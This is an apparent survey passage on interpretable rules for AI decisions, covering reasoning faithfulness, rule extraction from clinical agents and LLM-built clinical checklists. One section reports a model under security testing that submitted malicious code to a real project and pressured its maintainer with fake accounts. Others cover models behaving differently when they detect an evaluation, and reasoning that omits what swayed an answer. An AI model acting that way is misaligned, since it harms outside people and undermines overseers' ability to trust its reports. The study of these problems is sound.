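Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, rather than explaining the answer afterwards, but this reasoning can still leave out something that affected the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours one option. If a model switches to the hinted option, the hint affected its answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Across six kinds of hint, the reasoning mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

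Other comparisons are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, were substantially more faithful than models that do not reason at length, but the test used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses no planted hints and instead looks for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions but arguing differently each time. Reasoning models generally did better on this test too, but were "still not entirely faithful".

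Even a mention rate of 25% can be useful to someone who reads many cases. If each use of a hint has an independent 25% chance of being mentioned, the chance of at least one mention in 20 uses is $1 - 0.75^{20}$, or 99.7%. Reasoning that is a poor local explanation may thus still reveal a global pattern, unless the omission is systematic. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and 70% of the time after they swapped the candidates' genders. None of its explanations mentioned gender, so reading more of them would probably not have helped.

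A more direct check is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier study that cut short, paraphrased and inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models. If a model gives the same answer after a crucial step is reversed, it probably did not rely on that step. In a decision set, the effect of changing a rule is predictable. Lowering the threshold in R2 from 4 to 3 can change the label only for patients with a lactate of at least 3 but below 4. A written chain of reasoning has no such fixed link to the answer, and how faithful it is depends on the model and the task.

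### When a model's judgment and its action differ

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and separately questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

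Someone who only interviewed the model might have written the rule "if an attack would harm real people, do not attack", which would have been wrong. The model's written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. The model often concluded that the people involved were part of the simulation, for reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found invalid. They report similar results for models from other companies.

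The model may have followed such a rule and mistaken real people for simulated ones, but that would not explain why it so often judged them differently when asked directly. A language model can treat the same fact differently in a direct question and in a long hacking task, because the two are different inputs. A decision set that receives the value "real person: yes" applies the same rule in either case, so it cannot give one verdict in an interview and act on another.

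## From single predictions to agents that act in many steps

A decision set classifies a patient once, from a record that other people have filled in. A clinical agent helps to create the record. It may read a nurse's note, order a lactate test and recommend treatment only when the result arrives, so what it sees at each step depends on what it did earlier. Explaining such an agent means explaining a policy, which is a way of choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far:

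$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the original request, each $a$ is an action, each $o$ is what that action returned, and the symbol $\sim$ means the agent may pick its action partly at random. A rule about this policy could check what each tool returned, the sequence of events, and which tests the agent never ordered.

### Runs that differ and settings that change

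An agent's runs can differ even if the patient and the request are the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests that agents sometimes choose different plans on repeated runs of a well-specified task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose ways to measure such variation. They run each task several times and give an agent with success rate $p$ a score of $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

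Rabanser and colleagues also compare the paths an agent takes across runs. Suppose that one run reads the note, orders lactate and recommends treatment, while another orders lactate before it reads the note. Both runs contain the same actions, so they match perfectly on how often each action occurs, but they score only one third on the order of actions. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

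Randomness limits how well a fixed set of rules can match an agent. Suppose that after a certain history an agent orders a scan 80% of the time and a blood test 20% of the time. Rules that always predict the scan are right 80% of the time, while a second run of the agent would match the first only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). The rules therefore predict the agent's choice more accurately than a second run does, but they never predict the blood test, so a faithful surrogate would have to give the probability of each test.

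The policy can also change after someone has extracted rules from it. Rabanser and colleagues test what happens when a tool returns its fields in a different order, someone renames a parameter, or a user rephrases a request without changing its meaning. Hospitals routinely make changes like these. If the agent keeps a memory between patients, its behaviour can drift without any edits, while the extracted rules stay the same.

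### How disagreements add up

Suppose a surrogate predicts each of an agent's actions correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent. It then predicts all 20 actions in a 20-step run correctly with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. To do this for 90% of such runs, it would need to be about 99.5% accurate at each step.

Errors are rarely independent, and the same 95% can mean very different things:

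| How the errors fall | Share of 20-step runs matched completely |
|---|---|
| Independently | 36% |
| All in the same 5% of runs | 95% |
| Exactly one in every run | 0% |

Two surrogates can have the same per-step score but match very different shares of complete runs. One that fails only on patients with a rare disease may describe every other run perfectly, while one that always misses the same step, such as the moment when the agent stops ordering tests, describes no run correctly. Anyone who reports a per-step score should also report the share of complete runs that match.

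All this assumes that the surrogate is given the agent's real history before each prediction. Predicting a whole run in advance is harder, because the surrogate has to continue from its own predictions. If it wrongly predicts that the agent will not order a lactate test, it never gets a lactate result, and none of its rules that use that result can match.

Researchers have studied this problem for years in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a copy with error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states can make up to about $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it acts alone. The paper cites an example in which each output depends on the previous one. With an error rate of 5%, the formula for that example gives about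 six mistakes in 20 steps, where independent errors would give one. The copy does better if mistakes are easy to recover from. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the later loss, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the states that the copy itself reaches, the total extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case the quadratic growth remains even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, with a suitable way of scoring predictions, the amount of data needed does not have to grow with the length of the run, as long as the total reward stays within a fixed range and the learner's class of policies is simple enough. Its main results assume that this class contains the expert's policy.

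A short set of rules almost certainly cannot reproduce a language model's policy exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study cases where no available copy can match the expert exactly, for example because the expert uses the full history while the copy sees only the current state. A method that fits one step at a time can then choose a copy that is much worse over whole runs than the best one available, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Better methods exist in theory, but Rohatgi and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can improve much on this factor in general.

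### Training a surrogate on its own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. It lets the copy act, gets the expert's choice of action in each state the copy reached, and adds those choices to the training data. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) adapted DAgger to decision trees in a method called VIPER. The trees were meant to replace policies from reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

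1. Run the network and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Fit a decision tree to these examples, giving more weight to states where the worst action would lose a lot of reward.
3. Run the tree, record the states that it reaches, and get the network's choice for each.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, fit a new tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

For a version of the method called Q-DAgger, Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

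$$\text{reward}(\text{copy}) \;\ge\; \text{reward}(\text{network}) - T\varepsilon - \text{a small term},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average weighted error of the best available copy on all the collected states. The proof assumes that a run has at most $T$ steps and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. It also needs a network that can label any state, an estimate of the future reward from each action, and enough rounds of training. Finally, the measure of error must be convex, which roughly means that a learner can improve steadily without getting stuck. Trees do not meet that last condition, so VIPER itself is a heuristic and the guarantee does not cover it.

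The guarantee also concerns reward, which is different from faithfulness. Bastani and colleagues show this with a corridor, where the best policy in a 30-step version walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of 30. A copy that always walks left disagrees with this policy at only one step, but it misses the turn and gets nothing. Another copy always walks right and collects almost 30 at the other end. It is clearly the better controller, but it explains the original policy poorly because it disagrees with it at nearly every step.

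In the video game Pong, VIPER's 769-node tree matched the network's maximum score of 21 points, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. Even 769 nodes are too many for a person to keep in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can trace a decision through such trees with a computer's help but cannot work it out themselves.

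The trees were more useful for proofs. In a simplified version of Pong, a solver found that a 31-node tree could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree and proved that it would then never lose. The original network did not have this fault, though it may have had others. Proving that a surrogate has or lacks a fault therefore does not prove the same about the policy it copies.

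VIPER would be hard to apply to a clinical agent. Researchers could not let a half-trained surrogate order tests for real patients, so they would need a simulator that returns realistic notes and results. They could query the language model for its next action after any simulated history, but they would also need to estimate how much each wrong action matters. Without that estimate, VIPER uses the probability that the policy gives to each action. These probabilities may not reflect how much an error matters, because a language model may be very confident about a harmless choice and undecided about a dangerous one.

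### Running an explanation in the agent's place

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, January 2026) tested written explanations by turning them into rules and using the rules to choose actions. The agents were small neural networks trained on three simple control tasks and on a simulation of tilting mobile phone antennas. A language model only translated users' questions into database searches.

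The method records about 10,000 steps of an agent's behaviour and replaces each number with a level such as "low" or "high". For every action, it groups similar states in which the agent took that action and lists the conditions that the common ones share. A template turns the list into a sentence that begins "I do this action when". The method then turns the sentence back into rules, which form a decision set with a tie-break and a default. It weights each condition by the share of matching states in which the agent took the action, and chooses the action with the largest total weight. If a state matches no condition, the method applies the rules for the nearest one.

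In the antenna simulation, the rules that agreed least with the agent earned the most reward:

| Rules | Agreement with the agent | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels per input | 70% | 0.544 |
| Six levels per input | 79% | 0.497 |
| Six levels, adjusted for higher fidelity | 80% | 0.505 |
| The agent itself | | 0.554 |

Agreement of about 73% was far too low in another task, balancing a pole on a cart, where the rules reached only about 17% of the highest score. The rules for driving a car up a steep hill agreed with the agent on up to 94% of steps and completed the task in some attempts. Terra and colleagues explain the failures by noting that "a few mistakes can significantly affect the final outcome".

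Running the rules is a harder test than measuring their fidelity on recorded states, because the rules' earlier actions affect the states in which they are applied later. This test can reveal that an explanation leaves out a critical state. But the antenna results show that rules can perform a task well without doing it the way the agent does, so a hospital that wants to understand an existing agent needs to measure both fidelity and performance.

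### Finite-state models of whole runs

Rules describe an agent's choice at one step. A finite-state model describes the shape of a run, as a diagram of situations connected by arrows, each with the probability of moving from one situation to the next. In August 2026, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, introduced a method for learning such diagrams from the records of language model agents. It has to turn free text into symbols first:

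1. A language model reads the records of all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for what came back.
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and labels every step with one action category and one result category. For a clinical agent, a label might be "read note, new finding".
4. An algorithm called Alergia arranges the labelled runs in a tree and merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways.

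The last step can keep two situations with the same label separate if the agent tends to act differently after each. The diagram can therefore reflect some of the history, but only through the chosen labels.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs in each of 12 settings. Some diagrams were too large to read, so the team simplified them by keeping only the paths that lead to success, or only the most likely arrows, and by removing or merging loops. This reduced one diagram from 57 states to 7 and another from 41 to 7. In the second diagram, a step that mattered for success was no longer visible because it had been merged with other states.

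Lopez-Miguel and colleagues then measured whether the diagrams could help weaker language models. With software that tracked progress through the diagram and suggested one step at a time, a small model succeeded in 17 of 60 runs, up from 3, and a somewhat larger one succeeded in 23, up from 1. The software also prevented repetition and detected dead ends, which may account for part of the gain. This test measures whether a diagram contains good advice. They did not report how well the diagrams predict new runs of the original agent, and they have not yet tested whether people understand them. Twenty runs is also a small sample, because something the agent does in 5% of its runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of the twenty.

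Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, did test new runs, using simpler diagrams in which the current state is the last type of action. Across 12 datasets, the diagrams had 7 to 43 states and allowed at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. That is a weak test of an explanation, because a diagram can allow many next actions without indicating which one the agent will take. When they gave a language model the diagram's probabilities and had it predict the next action, it was right 46% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset.

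On one benchmark, a single diagram fitted the runs of four language models perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and instructions shape these diagrams more than the model does. A hospital could therefore replace the model inside its agent and see almost the same diagram, even if the new model recommended different treatments. The diagrams are still useful for monitoring, because measurements based on them predicted which runs would fail with an AUC of up to 0.94. But a state called "read note" doesn't include what the note said, which a clinician would usually want to know.

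### What to explain about a clinical agent

In the opinion article *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) give the example of an agent that has to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment. It might look up guidelines, assess bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a schedule of tests. Dinc and Ardic argue that such agents often fail because of how they handle the whole task, for example by stopping too early, using the wrong tool or not reporting that something is unclear, and that hospitals should evaluate complete tasks.

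A local explanation of one step may therefore be correct and still miss the problem. Suppose an agent sees patient B, who is 40 and breathes normally, and decides not to order a lactate test. It then recommends discharge because nothing in the record is abnormal. That reason is faithful for the last step, but B's lactate is 4.5, which the test would have shown. A useful local explanation would have to include the earlier decision and what led to it.

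The definition of a sufficient reason also needs to change. For an agent, a sufficient reason could be a set of facts in the history that keeps the probability of an action above some level, whatever else the history contains. Nobody can check all possible histories, so in practice this becomes something like an anchor. To explain why an agent did not recommend something else, researchers would need to change one fact and rerun the agent from that point many times. They would also have to invent plausible results for any new tests it ordered.

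A complete global explanation would cover every history, which is unrealistic, but more modest ones could still be valuable. A finite-state diagram can show where an agent loops or gives up. A statement such as "the agent never recommends this drug before checking kidney function" covers only one aspect of its behaviour, but a clinician can understand it at once, and software can check it in every recorded run. A proof about a decision set covers every possible input, but these checks can't rule out that the agent will violate the statement after a history that isn't in the records.

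### Tests that differ from use

Researchers usually extract rules from test runs, which tend to be tidier than real ones. The notes are complete, the tools work and the patients have a known diagnosis. Rabanser and colleagues make tools time out or return errors because agents encounter these faults in use. Rules learned from runs without such faults cannot describe what an agent does when the laboratory system stops responding.

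A model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), it might then behave better than usual because of the test, or worse because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Mythos 5 often concluded this when researchers replayed its hacking incident. Models often have the information they would need to recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe of the internal activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with an AUC above 0.7.

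A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two situations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that adding or deleting remarks about being tested has little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, but it also cites an experiment in which such changes affected how often models acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The effect is probably small for many models and tasks, but nobody can assume that it is small for a particular agent.

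Even a rare effect of this kind is a problem for rule extraction. Suppose an agent always checks kidney function before recommending a certain drug when it believes it is in a test, but does so only 70% of the time with real patients. In the test data, the predicate "this is a test" is always true. No learning algorithm can discover that a predicate matters if it never varies, so the extracted rule will be that the agent checks kidney function before recommending the drug. The rule will have 100% fidelity on further test cases, however many the researchers add. They could find the error only by comparing the rule with records of the agent's work on real patients.

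## Letting explicit rules make the decision

A researcher who watches an agent may conclude that it always checks kidney function before recommending a certain drug, but the agent could still skip the check with the next patient. A hospital could instead build the check into the software, which would block the recommendation until a program found a kidney result. The rule would then be part of how the system decides, rather than a description of its behavior that may be wrong. Language models can still write such rules in advance, or turn a patient's record into the values that the rules test.

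### Checklists that a language model helps to write

Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, describe AgentScore, a method for building checklists of at most six yes-or-no items. Each item that holds adds one point, and a patient whose total reaches a threshold counts as high risk. Doctors already use checklists like this, such as CURB-65 for pneumonia. One that AgentScore produced estimates the risk of death in cystic fibrosis from lung function (FEV1, the air a patient can force out in one second, as a percentage of the expected amount) and from antibiotic treatment:

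- FEV1 has fallen by at least 15% from its best value in five years.
- FEV1 is at most 50%.
- FEV1 is at most 30%.
- The patient needed intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

Two points mean high risk, so the checklist is equivalent to a decision set with six rules, one for each pair of items, and a low-risk default. The rules overlap heavily, but they can't conflict because they all have the same label. Any two items that hold are a sufficient reason for "high risk", and any three that fail are a sufficient reason for "low risk". An FEV1 of at most 30% is also a sufficient reason for "high risk" by itself, because it meets both the 30% item and the 50% item.

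AgentScore builds a checklist in four stages:

1. A language model receives a description of the variables and summary statistics, but no individual records. It proposes items in a fixed format, such as a threshold, a ratio of two measurements or a change over time.
2. A program tests each item on patient data. It keeps an item only if the item alone has an AUC of at least 0.60 and does not pick out almost the same high-risk patients as an item it has already kept.
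3. Another call to a language model removes items that make no clinical sense. This call can't add or change items.
4. A further call proposes a checklist from the remaining items and revises it up to ten times, while the program reports how well each version performs. The program keeps the best version and sets the threshold.

The finished checklist needs no language model, and a nurse could apply it on paper.

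Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks from American hospital databases, such as predicting deaths, long stays and kidney injury. The main experiments used GPT-5.

| Method | Mean AUC over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AutoScore, a points system with larger weights | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk, a learner of point scores | 0.68 |
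| RiskSLIM, a learner of point scores | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists, which selects from ready-made items | 0.62 |
| A language model alone, without the tests on data | 0.59 |

Restricting the model to a short checklist therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FasterRisk and RiskSLIM, because Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues limited the weights in both to −1, 0 and 1 to match the checklist format. The last row shows how much the method depends on testing the proposals against data.

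It is less clear that assembling the checklist requires a language model. FasterRisk reached an AUC of 0.69 when it chose from the items AgentScore had collected. A simple greedy selection reached only 0.53, but that figure is suspicious because every item in the collection had scored at least 0.60 on the validation patients. The tests on data can also let weak items through. For lung cancer patients, the final checklist predicted long stays with an AUC of 0.59 on new patients. This is below the minimum for a single item, so some items had probably passed by luck.

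Two further tests used data from a different hospital or country. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues built a checklist for deaths in intensive care at one hospital and tested it at another, where it ranked patients better than two established scores, SOFA and SAPS-I. They also built a cystic fibrosis checklist from British records and tested it on Canadian ones, where it did better than both the usual criteria for lung transplant referral and an FEV1 cut-off of 30%. These are stronger tests than a random split of one database. In intensive care, however, Optimal Checklists did slightly better than AgentScore when no measurements were missing.

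Unlike CORELS, AgentScore does not guarantee that its checklist is the best possible one. It can also miss a useful pattern if the language model never proposes it.

### Rules rewritten after each round of mistakes

In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the whole classifier as a Python function. The model starts with a statistical summary of each variable and a table, also written by a language model, of what medical knowledge suggests about each variable. After each version, the software shows the model some of the training patients that the function misclassified, including any that the previous version classified correctly. The model then makes a small edit and explains it. At the end, the software picks the version that did best on separate validation patients.

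Xu and colleagues tested the method on predicting depression from blood chemistry in UK Biobank, and on a private database of critical care patients called CCID. They compared it with ten other methods, including CORELS and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Half of the people in each test set were positive cases. The table gives the accuracy on the critical care data.

| Method | 10 training patients | 100 | 1,000 |
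|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Heuristic Learning | 0.641 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| CORELS | 0.509 | 0.708 | 0.712 |
| XGBoost | 0.519 | 0.697 | 0.769 |

Ten patients provide almost nothing to learn from, and the language model's medical knowledge partly makes up for that. With 1,000 patients, XGBoost is six points ahead and CORELS is about level.

Xu and colleagues emphasise F1, on which their method beat CORELS at every training size. But a classifier can raise its F1 by predicting "positive" more often. When half of the people are positive, predicting "positive" for everyone gives an F1 of 0.667. On the depression data, their method had an F1 between 0.587 and 0.623 in the main comparison and an accuracy of 53% to 58%, so those rules were not much better than guessing. XGBoost reached 67% accuracy on the same data with 3,000 training cases.

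The method looks more impressive when positive training cases are rare. With 50 negative cases for each positive one, XGBoost found only one of 1,500 cases of depression, while the written rules found 565 and wrongly flagged 377 of 1,500 people without depression. But XGBoost had to use a fixed cut-off of 50% probability, which a hospital could lower if it knew that positive cases were rare in the training data.

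The rules also depend on which language model writes them. GPT-5.5 wrote rules for depression that flagged 90% of people with the condition and 81% of people without it. These rules had the highest F1 of the seven versions tested but the lowest accuracy. Rules from Gemini 3.1 Pro were more balanced. A hospital that switched models could get rules that flag very different people, even with the same data and instructions.

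### What a reader can find in two short lists

Both methods above check the rules against data before using them. Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) skipped this check in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*. They gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the training data from a 303-patient dataset, asked each model once for if-then rules, and used the answers unchanged. Sonnet's rules were right for 80.3% of test patients and GPT-4o's for 70.5%. A random forest was right for 90.2%, and five other standard methods were each right for at least 86.9%.

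The gap between the forest and Sonnet's rules is only six of about 61 test patients. The comparison may also be flawed, because the reported precision and recall imply 29 positive test cases for the standard methods but 33 for the rules. The two groups were probably not scored against the same test labels, although the paper describes a single test set.

GPT-4o's list is short enough to check by hand. In it, "pain type" is a code for the kind of chest pain, "thal" is another test code, and ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise.

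1. If pain type is above 0, thal is at most 2 and maximum heart rate is above 150, then disease.
2. Else if pain type is above 0 and thal is at most 2, then disease.
3. Else if pain type is 0 and a scan shows at least one major vessel, then no disease.
4. Else if pain type is 0 and thal is above 2, then no disease.
5. Else if pain type is 0 and exercise causes chest pain, then no disease.
6. Else if ST depression is above 2, then no disease.
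7. Else if age is under 56 and pain type is above 0, then disease.
8. Else no disease.

Every patient who matches rule 1 would match rule 2 anyway, so heart rate makes no difference. A patient with pain type 0 gets "no disease" whatever the other values are, so rules 3 to 5 make no difference either. The list reduces to two rules and a default:

- If pain type is above 0 and thal is at most 2, then disease.
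- If pain type is above 0, age is under 56 and ST depression is at most 2, then disease.
- Default: no disease.

Alaswad and colleagues write that both lists rely on features such as the number of major vessels and chest pain during exercise. In GPT-4o's list, neither of these two features can change any answer, so a language model can evidently write rules that look more thorough than they are.

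The rules also seem to be reversed. Chest pain during exercise and a large ST depression usually suggest heart disease, but here they lead to "no disease", while being under 56 can lead to "disease". The simplest explanation is that 0 and 1 were swapped in the data file. A cardiologist could spot this quickly by reading the list, whereas a random forest trained on the same labels could score 90% without anyone noticing. This supports Rudin's case for readable models better than the accuracy figures do.

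### A program that follows the guideline

For many decisions, nobody needs to learn the rules because a medical guideline already states them. The difficulty is applying them to a record written in ordinary language. In October 2026, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, presented MedDEx, which divides this work between a language model and a program. For lung cancer, it works as follows:

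1. The language model reads the record and fills in a form with facts such as tumour size, affected lymph nodes, gene mutations and earlier treatment.
2. The program calculates the cancer's stage from these facts and follows the guideline's branches to one of nine treatment situations, such as "operation complete, consider further treatment".
3. The language model writes a treatment plan, using the guideline text for that situation.

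Two stronger language models drafted the program's code, and Lu and colleagues checked it against the guidelines before the tests. The tests used small models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table compares MedDEx with the best result among methods in which the language model applies the guideline itself. The first two rows are for Qwen3-8B, and the others are for Qwen2.5-7B on English records.

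| Test | MedDEx | Best method without a rule program |
|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE, correct option | 69.7% | 69.4% |
| MEGA-CDP, agreement with the guideline's conclusion | 96.3% | 83.7% |
| LungCURE, exact cancer stage | 26.9% | 7.3% |
| LungCURE, score for agreement with the doctor's plan | 57.6 | 49.2 |

The program hardly helps on MedGUIDE because the guideline often leaves several options open and the language model still has to choose among them. It helps much more on MEGA-CDP, where the answer depends on following the guideline's path correctly.

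Most staging errors occur because the model misses or misreads a fact in the record, since the program calculates the stage the same way for every patient. A lung cancer stage has three parts: T for the tumour, N for the lymph nodes and M for distant spread. MedDEx got T right for 52% of patients, N for 71% and M for 67%, but all three for only 27%. Some of these errors don't change the treatment, because patients at different stages can receive the same one. When Lu and colleagues let the language model determine the stage instead of the program, accuracy for the exact stage fell by 18.8 points, but agreement with the doctors' plans fell by only 1.3 points.

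A rule program is of little use if its inputs are poor. In the full system, the program selected the same treatment situation as the doctor's plan for 67% of patients. This fell to 25% when the same program received a free-text summary and a stage that the model had guessed. LCAgent, an earlier system that also selects the treatment situation with rules, scored 39.5 for agreement with doctors' plans, below several methods with no rule program.

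### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

Lu and colleagues compared the program with the easier approach of pasting the guideline into the prompt and telling the model to follow it. Both were given the same patient facts and the correct stage. The program's choice of treatment situation matched the doctor's plan for 79.9% of patients. The model's choice matched for 38.3% when it was given only a list of the nine situations, and for 59.5% when it was also given the guideline's rules word for word. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples lowered the figure to 35.4%.

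These figures measure agreement with doctors, who may have good reasons to depart from a guideline. They also indicate how well the model followed the rules, because the gap between the two scores is again the minimum rate at which the model and the program disagreed. They disagreed on at least 20.4% of all patients and at least 37.7% of those with metastatic cancer, even though the model was given the rules and the same facts as the program. The test shows that giving a model a rule does not ensure that it follows the rule, though larger models would probably do better.

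*Trace2Policy* is often harder to interpret on this point. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, worked on appeals at a Chinese parcel company, where auditors decide who is liable for damaged goods. A language model first drafted rules from records of two experts at work. Zha and colleagues then refined the rules over eight rounds by grouping the errors by cause and correcting the rules responsible. The refined rules also went into a Python program, which staff extended during 22 days of use. The results come from five different sets of cases:

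| Cases | What decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 111 cases, average of five language models | No rules | 70.3% |
| | First draft of the rules, as text | 69.2% |
| | Refined rules, as text | 78.9% |
| 993 production cases | Approve every appeal | 74.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 with refined rules, as text | 69.8% |
| | Program | 79.6% |
| 1,462 production cases | Approve every appeal | 76.6% |
| | Program | 77.3% |
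| 894 production cases | Approve every appeal | 74.6% |
| | Program | 76.8% |
| 139 held-out cases | Claude Opus 4.6 with no rules | 82.7% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 with refined rules, as text | 77.2% |
| | Program | 74.1% |

At one point, Zha and colleagues compare the 69.2% for rules as text with the program's 76.8% to 79.6%, as if only the form of the rules had changed. But the 69.2% is for unrefined rules on 111 cases, while the program used refined rules with three weeks of additions, on different cases. The fairest comparison is on the 993 production cases, where the refined rules reached 69.8% as text and 79.6% as code. But the code still contained additions that the text lacked, and staff had used those cases to develop the code. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the code from that of the additions.

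The program's advantage is also small. On the 1,462 cases, it beat approving everything by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, though it caught some appeals that deserved rejection. The production labels may also make the program look better than it is, because the auditors saw the system's recommendation before deciding. On the 139 held-out cases, Opus without rules did better than both the program and Opus with rules.

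The models might have followed the first draft and still shown only the small difference between 69.2% and 70.3%, because its rules might have been bad. On the held-out cases, the first draft lowered Opus from 82.7% to 74.1%, so it clearly influenced the model. Good rules in a prompt can also help. In a legal test about hearsay, refined rules raised the average accuracy of three models from 80.7% to 92.2% on 64 cases. A prompt can thus greatly change what a model does, but only code guarantees that the rule applies every time.

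### What the rules explain

In the earlier notation, $q$ turns a record into predicates and $g$ turns the predicates into an answer. In the designs described here, $g$ is the actual decision step, whereas in rule extraction from a language model it is a guess about how the model decides. Anyone with the values on the form can recompute the answer, find a sufficient reason for it, and work out which change would alter it. The rules need no fidelity score because there is no second model whose answers they have to match.

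That guarantee covers only what happens after the form is filled in. Suppose a note mentions a metastasis and the language model misses it. The program's explanation will be that it chose treatment for non-metastatic cancer because the form listed no distant spread. This accurately describes how the program decided, but the patient's cancer has spread. In the lung cancer tests, a second language model graded explanations of the cancer's stage. Those built from the program's rules scored 70.8 out of 100, against 46.5 for the first model's own explanations of the same stages, yet only 27% of those stages were fully correct. A clear explanation could make a reader less likely to check the stage against the note.

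The form does make such errors easier to find. A clinician can compare it with the record line by line. If the plan is wrong, the clinician can tell whether the error is in the facts, the stage, the choice of situation or the final text. The final text needs checking too, because MedDEx gives the language model the right section of the guideline, but the model still writes the plan and nothing forces it to stay within that section.

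Even a correctly copied value can mean something other than what the rule assumes. The parcel company's system displayed each case's current liability code, which could already reflect a change made during the review. Rules that used it as the original code were systematically wrong until Zha and colleagues traced the problem. A medication list that shows a patient's current drugs would cause the same error in a rule about what the patient was taking on admission.

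The rules also don't show why someone proposed them. In Medical Heuristic Learning, every branch of the code has a comment giving a medical reason, but the software doesn't check whether the reason is correct, and the language model may have written it to fit a threshold it chose from the statistics. These comments deserve the same caution as any other account a model gives of its own reasoning. A reader can judge the rule without them by testing it on patients and asking whether it makes medical sense.

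AgentScore's check for clinical sense could hide faults in the data. It would probably reject a rule that nail infections lower the risk of diabetes, which is fine for the checklist, but that odd pattern led physicians to discover a fault in the diabetes data.

### Cases that no rule foresees

A fixed program can only use facts that someone thought to include. A language model might use a note saying that a patient lives alone and can't return for treatment, but a program with no field for this will recommend the same plan it would for anyone else. Adding fields and exceptions helps until the rules become too long to read. The parcel company's program has 1,193 lines. When staff replaced the refined rules with a simple tree of four rules, accuracy on the 111 cases fell to 66.8%.

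Explicit rules also need maintenance. Xu and colleagues simulated a hospital that switches from recording one set of sepsis criteria to another, with only 40 patients available for the update. The language model revised the old rules instead of starting again, which left a visible record of what had changed. But starting from the old rules did not improve accuracy. The revised rules were right for 58.9% of patients, compared with 59.1% for rules written from scratch.

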